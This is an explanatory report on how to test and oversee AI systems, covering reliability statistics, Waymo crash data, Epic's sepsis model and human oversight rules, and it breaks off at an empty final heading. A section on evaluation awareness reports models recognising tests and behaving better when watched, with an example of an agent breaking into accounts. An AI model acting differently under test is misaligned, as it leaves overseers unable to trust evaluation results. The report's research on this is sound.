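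Insurance claims are a useful check because people other than the developer file them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent against newer cars with modern driver-assistance systems, so the advantage doesn't come just from comparing new cars with old ones.

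Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by December 2025 and now adds about 50 million a quarter. At that pace it would pass 435 million in the spring of 2027. Kalra and Paddock were right that nobody would drive such distances before release, but wrong if they are taken to mean that nobody ever would. Waymo collected most of its evidence while carrying passengers. Because injuries are much more common than deaths, it could learn about them while its fleet was still small.

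RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a scenario in which Americans could buy self-driving cars in 2020 that were 10 percent safer than the average driver. The cars become about 90 percent safer by 2035 and save about 1.1 million lives by 2070. Without that improvement, they would save far fewer. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, however, it would take about 51 billion miles to show that a car with 10 percent fewer deaths is safer than human drivers. A regulator who required that proof would keep the car off the road forever, but one who didn't might approve a car that was 10 percent worse. The sensible course is to allow a small fleet and let it grow as the injury data come in.

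### Why testing can't show extreme reliability

Aviation authorities set much stricter limits than one death per 100 million miles. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a flight computer that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a 10-hour flight. A computer that just meets this limit fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years for a single failure.

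Butler and Finelli of NASA examined three possible shortcuts. One is to record how quickly a program improves as engineers remove bugs and project the trend forward. In one experiment, removing six bugs cut a program's failures from 98 percent of inputs to fewer than one in 1,000. But on the same trend, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation limit, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

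Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. To show that shared failures were rare enough, engineers would need as much testing as before. The same doubt applies when an office has a second AI model check the first, especially if both were trained on similar data.

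The most promising shortcut is to test faster than real time. A flight computer handles 10 or more inputs a second, so its tests can't run much faster than the flight. But if a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could expect to reach the aviation limit in about 16 months. Many administrative systems are closer to the second case. A computer can process a million test claims overnight, but checking the results still requires someone to know the right answer to each claim.

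Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, and that the main doubts were now whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program that checked the results was correct. They also complained that people credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, though they had never set one. How much anyone can show depends on the system and on how much testing the buyer can afford.

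Scheduled air travel is remarkably safe, as Strigini (2025) acknowledges, even though nobody demonstrated these failure rates in advance. Its record shows that careful engineering can produce excellent software without a statistical proof. But the record became evidence only after millions of flights, and it concerns software that people wrote and checked line by line, so a vendor of learned software can't use it as evidence for its own system. Littlewood and Strigini thought that if nobody could prove a system met a requirement, authorities should openly accept a higher risk, at least at first, or not deploy the system.

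### Counting earlier evidence

The zero-failure bound does not account for what the tester knew before she began. Bayesian statistics lets her use that knowledge. She first assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, based on what she already knows. These probabilities are called her prior, and she updates them using the test results.

In a simple version, she decides how many clean trials her earlier evidence is worth. Suppose a similar model has a good record in another office, and she counts that record as 2,000 clean trials. She then needs only 995 more to reach 2,995. But this prior means she was already about 86 percent sure that the failure rate was below one in 1,000. If the other office's payslips were easier to read, much of that confidence is unjustified.

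In an extreme example from Littlewood and Strigini, an engineer wants to claim that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but has tested it for only 1,000 hours, with no failures. In one of their calculations, she could make the claim only if she had put the chance at 46 percent before the test, which raised it by four percentage points. If she had instead started by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the same test would let her claim an even chance of only another 1,000 hours without failure.

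Bayesian methods are still legitimate. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, defends them by arguing that anyone developing a car would take many precautions, which give some reason for confidence before it drives a mile. Its author, who had reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem with colleagues, also warns that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it. A tester should therefore publish her prior, state the evidence behind it, and show how the result changes if a sceptic gives that evidence half the weight. In the payslip example, the sceptic would ask for 1,995 new trials.

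### When a clean trial doesn't count

The formula assumes that trials are independent. Suppose the office tests 3,000 payslips, 100 from each of 30 employers, and the model either reads an employer's layout correctly or misreads every payslip that uses it. The office has in effect run only 30 trials, which show that the model misreads fewer than about one layout in 10. Similarly, running the same payslip 100 times through a program that always gives the same answer provides no more evidence than running it once.

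Deaths in the same crash aren't independent, so the blog Driverless Future argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead. Its figure is 291 million miles, only slightly more than RAND's 275 million. The cars in a fleet also run the same software, which is a more serious problem because one fault could cause crashes in several cities on the same day.

The trials also have to resemble real use. If a tenth of the office's payslips are handwritten and none of those are in the test, the model could misread every handwritten one and still pass. Even a representative sample gives little evidence about small groups. If 150 of the 3,000 payslips belong to seasonal workers, a test with no failures shows only that the model fails on fewer than about 2 percent of theirs. Waymo's record has a similar limit because its cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped beforehand (Quartz,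 2026).

Failures that nobody notices are counted as successes. If the people checking the output catch only half of the failures, the office needs about 6,000 clean trials instead of 3,000. If they catch none, no number of clean trials is enough. Michigan's unemployment agency could have counted tens of thousands of fraud findings as correct because nobody had appealed.

Unnoticed failures can also distort the human benchmark. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that about 25 percent of injuries and 60 percent of crashes go unreported. Without a correction for this, a comparison makes human drivers look safer than they are and understates Waymo's advantage. The 7.1-million-mile study corrected for underreporting.

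### What an update does to the count

The formula also assumes that the system stays the same. Strictly speaking, an update resets the count to zero, because the earlier trials tested a different system. Waymo is now on the sixth generation of its driving system and is starting to use it in a new model of car, so a series of related systems drove its 270 million miles.

This matters more for rarer failures. Suppose Waymo made one major update every quarter and counted only the 50 million miles driven since the last one. Human drivers would have about 190 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo about 34, which is still a clear difference. But a quarter without deaths would show only that Waymo's death rate was below about 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human rate in 2013.

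Developers often update a system because it has failed. Suppose the payslip model makes its first mistake on trial 2,000 and the vendor corrects the model. The corrected model needs 2,995 failure-free trials of its own, and the 1,999 earlier successes don't count toward them. These trials must use new payslips, since the vendor may have adjusted the model until it got the old ones right. Rerunning the old payslips is still worthwhile, because it is an easy way to find answers that the update has made worse.

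A Bayesian tester can give partial weight to trials run before a system was changed, but she has to justify how much. If programmers change one rule in a hand-written program, they may be able to show that the rest behaves as before. They can't show this after retraining a learned model, so the earlier trials deserve much less weight. Medical device makers can agree on some updates with the US regulator in advance, which at least settles what new evidence each update needs.

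If an office can check 1,000 payslips a month and its vendor updates the model every month, the office can never show that the current version's failure rate is below about one in 330. To show a rate of one in 1,000, it would have to check three times as many payslips a month or have the vendor leave the model unchanged for three months.

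## Whether test results carry over to real use

Even if a payslip model passes 2,995 trials in one office, another office needs a reason to expect the same result on its own payslips. Hospitals have learned much about this problem from sepsis-prediction software, because researchers have repeatedly checked one widely used product's performance against its maker's figures.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

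Sepsis occurs when the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. More than half of American hospitals use medical-record software from Epic Systems, which offers them a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold.

Epic developed and validated the first version of its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so a perfect model has an AUC of 1 and random guessing gives 0.5.

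In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
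| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18 percent of all stays but caught only 33 percent of the sepsis cases, and 12 percent of the stays it flagged involved sepsis.

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients, and had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. But the threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and Michigan Medicine had adopted it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The model already missed two-thirds of the cases at that threshold, and a higher one would have reduced false alarms only by missing more. It also couldn't have changed the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

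A better argument for Epic was that the model flagged 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time. They were 7 percent of all the sepsis patients, not 7 percent of those clinicians missed, as press reports said. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each of the 183. If a check took five minutes, that would be about three hours of work per patient found, which a hospital might well consider worthwhile. The work would take longer if the model flagged the same people repeatedly.

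### Predicting what doctors already suspect

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from what Epic had trained the model to predict. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted every case billed as sepsis, although billing practices differ between hospitals. Epic also dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. In Singh's view, Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it measured how well the model predicted sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it.

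Recognised sepsis was therefore a proxy target, or stand-in, as health costs were for ImpactPro. The first version used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, and the model raises the patient's score at 12:15. A study that counts every score during the stay will count this as a correct prediction, although the doctor already suspected sepsis.

University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study that measured this effect in 77,000 adults. Over the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above patients without it 87 percent of the time. The figure fell to 62 percent when the researchers used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 53 percent, close to chance, when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture (a lab test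 for infection in the blood), which is when a warning would have been most useful.

Independent researchers have to use a proxy too. Many follow Sepsis-3, an international definition, which they usually apply to medical records by looking for organ damage together with an order for a culture and antibiotics. If a patient has sepsis and nobody treats her for it, she counts as not having it, and an alert about her counts as a false alarm. The studies may therefore misclassify an unknown number of the model's most valuable warnings.

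### The second version

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the new version uses the Sepsis-3 definition, which Epic says didn't exist when it developed the original. Hospitals can retrain the new version on data from their own past patients.

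In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned it first. To compare the systems, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | Threshold (0–100) | AUC | Positive predictive value |
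|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, and this time the developer's figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were about right. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

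The 60 percent figure leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour unless a blood count was available, and they excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. These exclusions removed 30 percent of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model gave no usable warning in any of those cases, it caught about 42 percent of all Michigan's sepsis cases.

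By Epic's count, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version of its sepsis model in August 2025, and more than 100 still had the old one. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model across three studies. Epic's models for hospital readmission and end-of-life care also did worse than the company had reported. Epic responded in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies tested its first-generation models. That is a fair defence of the new version, but it doesn't help patients in hospitals that still use the old one.

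### Different patients

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. Within a few weeks in early 2020, COVID-19 changed which patients were in hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. The share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 percent. Although the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients, daily alerts increased from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained.

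Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. These figures therefore don't show that the model became less accurate. But even a correct alert might have led to the wrong treatment for a virus, because staff had planned their response to sepsis around bacterial infections.

There is better evidence that differences between groups of patients lower accuracy. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version, without local tuning, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. Its AUC was 0.86 for patients aged 34 to 69 but 0.75 for those over 69, and it flagged about a third of the older patients who didn't have sepsis. A hospital that mostly treats elderly people shouldn't expect the overall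 AUC of 0.86. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* also reports worse results in hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

### Rarer cases

A sepsis model's positive predictive value depends on the base rate, or how common the condition is, just as the invented fraud detector's did. The first version caught 33 percent of sepsis cases in Michigan and wrongly flagged 17 percent of other patients. Sepsis occurred in 6.6 percent of stays there, so in every 10,000 stays the model would flag 218 of 660 sepsis cases and 1,588 of the others, giving a positive predictive value of 12 percent. MetroHealth's overall sepsis rate is 2.2 percent. With the same error rates, the model would flag 73 of 220 sepsis cases there and 1,663 others, and its positive predictive value would be 4 percent. Staff would have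 to check 24 flagged patients to find one case, instead of eight.

But a hospital can't rely on this calculation alone, because the error rates usually change too. In the 2026 validation, the second version wrongly flagged 17 percent of patients without sepsis at Michigan. Applying that rate to MetroHealth would have given a positive predictive value of 6 percent, but the actual value was 20 percent. MetroHealth's patients were easier to classify, perhaps because more of them already had sepsis when they arrived.

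Base rates can also make some figures look much better or worse than they are. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports on a model for children that detected 36 percent of 189 sepsis cases among 166,943 emergency visits in New York. Its positive predictive value was only 3 percent, but about one visit in 900 involved sepsis, so a visit with an alert was roughly 27 times as likely to involve sepsis as the average visit. In Michigan, an alert from the first adult model less than doubled the likelihood.

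The article also notes that 99 percent of the children who triggered no alert didn't have sepsis, but a program that never raised an alert would have scored 99.9 percent. The main problem is the model's low sensitivity, particularly for Black children, as it caught only 22 percent of their sepsis cases. Epic replied that the study and the model used different criteria for sepsis, and that each hospital configures the model for its patients.

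### How staff respond

A tool can change the outcomes that researchers later use to judge it. Suppose a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason. The patient now meets the Sepsis-3 criteria, so the alert counts as correct. If the alert instead prompts a doctor to treat a patient early enough to prevent organ damage, the patient never meets the criteria, and the useful alert counts as a false alarm.

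The four-system study couldn't measure this effect because staff were already acting on the alerts. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the new version arrived, which suggests that the alerts hadn't created many extra diagnoses. But every site had previously used the old model, so those historical levels may already have included its influence.

Staff also decide which alerts they see. Many hospitals silence further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first, so an early false alarm could block a later alert that the patient needs. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence and judged each prediction separately by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, not just by whether the model gave a high score at some point before onset. By this standard, the AUC was 0.62 without silencing and 0.53 with it.

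The AUC of 0.62 probably underestimates how well a tuned model would perform. Wong and colleagues also judged each prediction separately over a four-hour window and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86. Even so, at most 4 percent of the alerts in this analysis were right. Nurses respond to individual alerts, so a hospital that knows only the per-patient result will underestimate how often nurses find nothing wrong.

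### What benchmarks measure

Developers usually advertise general-purpose models with benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing systems under the same conditions. Burden and colleagues distinguish an observation, such as a score on an arithmetic test, from a construct, such as arithmetical ability. A benchmark has construct validity if its score is good evidence of the ability that people take it to measure. Developers can damage that validity by repeatedly adjusting a model to do well on the same test.

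In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Roughly half of the benchmarks aimed to measure something vague or disputed, such as reasoning or harmlessness, and only 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models. A benchmark may also combine abilities that a buyer would want to measure separately. If a puzzle requires an answer in an unusual format, a model can solve the puzzle but get no credit because it got the format wrong.

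Programming tests can also be unreliable, even though a computer can run the answers. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real software projects, and a model passes a task if its code passes a set of prepared tests. In February 2026, OpenAI reported auditing 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

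These two faults distort scores in opposite directions, so a buyer can't tell whether a given score is too high or too low. A competent programmer could write correct code for the 82 tasks and still fail them, while a model could pass some of them by remembering the published solution. The 59.4 percent figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that models tended to fail, and those are more likely to be faulty.

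A benefits office would learn little about how well a model handles its payslips even from a benchmark without such faults. Burden and colleagues point out that developers and regulators use "capability evaluations" to decide whether a model is safe to release, while adopters use the same term for finding out whether it can do a particular job. The office has to do the second kind of evaluation itself.

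### Models that recognise a test

A language model may be able to tell that someone is testing it, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which ones came from tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Much more capable models have appeared since, so 0.83 is a poor guide to current models' ability.

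Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. Anthropic found some evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, does so. The model sometimes remarked that a scenario looked like a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with that recognition, it misbehaved more often in some tests.

Suppose the benefits office wants to show that an AI agent breaks into accounts in fewer than one case in 1,000, and the agent passes 2,995 trials. If it recognises 80 percent of them as tests and always behaves well when it does, only about 599 trials provide any evidence, enough to support a limit of about one case in 200. The office won't know what share of the tests the agent recognises, so it can't simply correct for this. Building tests from real past claims would make them harder to recognise, but an agent might still notice that a bank's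 website is a copy.

### Local validation and silent trials

Local validation, in which a hospital tests a model on its own patients before using it, is worth doing because the threshold a hospital needs can differ from another's. In the 2026 results, the threshold was 37 at Emory and 14 at Michigan, so a hospital that needed Michigan's but copied Emory's would miss many more cases. Wong and colleagues say hospitals commonly install such tools without local validation.

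The hospital needs enough cases and people who can analyse them. To estimate a sensitivity of about 60 percent to within five percentage points, it needs roughly 370 sepsis patients, which at MetroHealth's sepsis rate means the records of about 17,000 patients. The paediatric model would require more than 300,000 emergency visits, so a small hospital would have to pool its data with others. The hospital also can't learn from past records how staff will respond to alerts, and the results will overstate the model's performance if the analyst includes scores calculated after doctors had acted.

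In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients but nobody sees its output. This shows whether live data reach the model properly and on time, and it prevents alerts from changing the outcomes. Because the cases are real, they also give a language model fewer cues that it is being tested. The Boston hospitals ran Epic's second version silently from mid-August to the end of October 2024.

A silent trial withholds warnings that might help patients. During those 11 weeks, the model gave a high score in about 650 stays before sepsis began, typically by two hours, and no doctor received the warning. The doctors may well have noticed many of these patients themselves. Running a tool silently is also impractical once staff depend on it. The four health systems couldn't silence both versions to compare them, so they used the new one and ran the old one in the background. A silent trial also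 can't show whether patients would benefit, because nobody acts on the model's scores.

### Randomised trials

A hospital can test whether patients benefit by showing staff the alerts for only a randomly chosen group of patients, as the child protection agency did with its scores. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) did this with 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth. They used the first version of Epic's model and also notified a pharmacist. Patients whose alerts staff could see received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others.

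A model with poor accuracy in one hospital helped speed up treatment in another. The pharmacists may deserve much of the credit, and the trial can't separate their contribution from the model's, so a hospital that installs the alert without the pharmacist shouldn't expect the same result. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to show that a tool is useful or useless.

Studies without random assignment are easier to run but harder to interpret. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies of various alert systems and found a 19 percent lower risk of death where hospitals used them. Hospitals that introduce alerts often improve other parts of sepsis care at the same time, so the alerts may not have caused all of the difference. Epic defends its paediatric model by citing a study in which children in Atlanta received fluids faster after the hospital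 introduced the model, but other changes in care may also explain some of that improvement.

A trial large enough to show whether the model reduces deaths would be expensive. About 14 percent of patients died in the combined studies. A trial would need about 4,900 sepsis patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 19 percent relative reduction in that rate. MetroHealth had 1,850 in just over a year, so it would need nearly three years, during which the vendor might replace the model. The results would also be less certain to apply to hospitals with different patients or fewer staff. A later section covers trials of how clinicians work with AI.

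### Monitoring and approved updates

Monitoring after release can detect changes that no earlier test could have included. A hospital can easily count alerts without waiting to learn which patients had sepsis. In 2020, such a count would have revealed the change within weeks. The hospital then needs someone with the time to investigate and the authority to switch the model off.

Staff can't tell from an alert count whether the alerts are right, and the count may stay steady while the model misses a new kind of patient. To find missed cases, staff have to examine a sample of patients who triggered no alert. At a sepsis rate of 2 percent, most of these checks will find no missed case. Monitoring also detects harm only after some patients have suffered it.

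If monitoring reveals a problem, the developer may need to update the model, and a regulator then has to decide whether to review it again. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices seek advance approval for a range of updates through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Congress authorised these plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI products two years later.

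The maker of a pneumonia detector, for example, might plan to retrain it on images from new X-ray machines. It could promise to release an update only if the detector still catches at least 90 percent of cases in a fresh set of images. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release updates that meet this condition without a new application. The plan would not cover using the detector to look for tumours.

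The maker saves time on each review but has to predict its updates and keep collecting new test images, because it may have fitted the detector to the old ones. A plan like this also covers only changes the maker makes. When COVID-19 reached the 24 hospitals, the patients changed but the sepsis model did not, so a plan for updates would not have required anyone to retest it.

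## What a human overseer must be able to do

However carefully an agency tests and monitors a system, some of the system's mistakes will affect people. Lawmakers often rely on a human overseer to catch these mistakes, but they have taken less care to specify what the overseer needs for this task.

### Three kinds of oversight rule

Green collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. They are 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scores in American criminal justice and child protection. He sorted them by the principle each one emphasised.

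Twenty of them, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. In the best-known, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 gives people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Twelve of these laws and bills also let people ask for a human review afterwards. An agency can get around the restriction by having an employee click "approve" on every case, because the decision is then no longer solely automated, at least by the letter of the law. The right to a review is weak because a claimant has to know about it and ask, and by then she may have gone weeks without money.

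Another 14 documents require human discretion, meaning that someone must be free to depart from the algorithm's recommendation. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses an algorithm in high-impact cases. But an agency can write this freedom into its manual even if nobody ever uses it.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on judges' discretion in *State v. Loomis* (2016), when it let them consider COMPAS scores in sentencing. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory. The scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to show them to judges if they may not change any.

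The remaining seven documents call for "meaningful" human input to prevent rubber-stamping. None of them defines the word precisely, but Green finds three common elements. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the algorithm works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the output. An agency can also meet these requirements superficially, by adding an override button, giving reviewers an afternoon of training and having them tick a box to confirm that they considered all the evidence.

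How often reviewers agree with an algorithm is, on its own, a poor test of whether they are overseeing it. Some European and British guidance warns that if they nearly always agree, the algorithm's decisions should count as solely automated. But reviewers should nearly always agree with an excellent system, and a reviewer who wants to look independent can reverse a few decisions at random. Green adds that an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent overrides.

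His counts don't show how common each approach is worldwide, because he deliberately looked for documents about a few controversial risk scores. Those documents make up ten of the 14 that insist on discretion.

### What the EU AI Act requires

One of the seven documents was the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act. In the final law, Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) summarises what the overseer must be able to do.

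Suppose an AI system in a benefits office recommends paying or rejecting each claim, and a caseworker has to confirm or overrule 200 recommendations a day. If she works eight hours without a break, she has 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each.

| Ability | What the caseworker would need | How the office could provide it in form only |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits | She knows which kinds of claim it gets wrong, and how often | It sends her an 80-page manual |
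| Stay alert to automation bias | She notices when she is about to accept a recommendation without having read the file | It shows her a video about automation bias |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 80 means that 80 percent of such claims are valid | It colours high scores green |
| Disregard or override the output | She can pay a claim that the system would reject, and the money goes out | It lets her override, but each override takes 20 minutes of paperwork |
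| Stop the system | She can halt it if its recommendations suddenly stop making sense | It lets her close the program on her own screen while the system keeps running elsewhere |

Most entries in the middle column depend on the office as well as the provider. Article 26 therefore requires the deployer, here the office, to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. Neither article limits how many files an overseer may have to check in a day, so an office could appoint a capable person with full authority and still give her more files than she can properly check.

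The office may also be unable to tell the caseworker what she needs to know, such as a weakness in the system that nobody has disclosed to the office. Punzi and colleagues warn that if a product contains another company's general-purpose model, missing technical information can make it hard for the deployer to oversee the product.

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that a regulator can see whether an office assigned and trained a caseworker to oversee the system, but not whether she can catch a mistake. He thinks a provider can prove this only by promising to pay if the oversight fails. He overstates the difficulty, because an inspector could slip claims with known answers into the caseworker's queue and count how many errors she finds. There is still time to develop such checks because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules for systems like this one from August 2026 to December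 2, 2027.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

The abilities in Article 14 are a list without a theory behind it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, try to supply one. They begin with the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk, and ask what a person needs in order to achieve it. They conclude that she is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

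- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't give her this, and neither does an office that ignores her objections.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
- Self-control: she can decide on that action and carry it out. Someone who is exhausted may be unable to, and so may someone whose work is so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
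- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

On their account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person with the right intentions.

The caseworker has causal power as long as the office carries out her overrides. Her epistemic access is doubtful, because she can't read 30 pages of medical records in 2 minutes and 24 seconds. Her self-control probably gets worse during the afternoon. Her intentions may also suffer if the office rewards her for closing files quickly. Sterz and colleagues note that overseers may let a bad output stand if they have to write a report whenever they override one. Even a conscientious person will be tempted to approve an output with one click if overriding it takes 20 minutes.

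Article 14 does not address this last problem. The five abilities it lists concern power and knowledge, and the one about automation bias touches on self-control, but a caseworker could have all five and still not care about doing the oversight well.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four groups of three people 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline answers. The groups were small, and participants' impressions don't show how many errors they caught.

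The caseworker could also read only some of the files. Suppose she catches 90 percent of the errors in the files she reads when she spends 24 minutes on each. She can then read 20 files a day, and if she picks them at random, she will catch only 9 percent of all errors. If the system can instead flag 40 doubtful files that contain 60 percent of its errors, she will have 12 minutes for each. If she catches 80 percent of the errors in those files, she will catch 48 percent of all errors. But she will never see the errors in files the system rated as clear. Michigan's fraud software, for instance, treated an unanswered questionnaire as a clear case of fraud.

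Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much knowledge or power is enough, because this varies between jobs. That is reasonable, but it limits the use of their conditions. An office can use them to design the caseworker's job or to work out why she keeps missing errors, but it has to test whether she catches errors to find out whether she knows enough.

### More than one overseer

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the work on the four conditions, sets out a broader framework. Under this framework, oversight is assessed by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This avoids having to decide in the abstract how much an overseer must know.

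They describe three levels of success. The easiest is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. The next is error detection, where the person finds mistakes in the system's outputs. The hardest is synergy, where the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

Sterz and colleagues mention a method that could help with handover. The system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a probability chosen in advance. The system decides a claim if the set contains only "pay" or only "reject", and leaves it to the caseworker if the set contains both. She would then have fewer files and more time for each. The probability is guaranteed only while new claims resemble those used to set up the method.

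Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. The caseworker oversees individual claims in real time. A systemic overseer, such as an analyst, looks at results from many claims and can have the system retrained or redesigned. A compliance officer makes sure the office meets its legal and contractual duties.

The systemic layer can catch errors that are almost invisible in a single file. An employee who opened one Michigan case saw a worker who had apparently earned $500 every week, which looks normal. An analyst who opened 1,000 cases might have noticed that an implausible number of people had earned exactly the same amount every week for 13 weeks, and asked where the figures came from.

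The framework's questions for each layer are whether the overseers have the right information, can notice it, can interpret it correctly and can intervene, and whether intervening would be practical. Gaube and colleagues turned these questions into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, it revealed that each of two overseers might leave a problem to the other. Extra layers can make it easier for everyone to assume that somebody else is checking. The hiring example shows that the template prompts useful questions, but not that organisations using it catch more errors.

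None of these arrangements guarantees that the caseworker will stay good at her job. Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it. After two years of confirming recommendations, the caseworker may struggle to decide a difficult claim from scratch, and may therefore struggle to recognise when the system has decided one wrongly. The office could have her decide some claims without seeing a recommendation, which would keep her in practice and show whether her judgment was getting worse.

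### Meaningful human control

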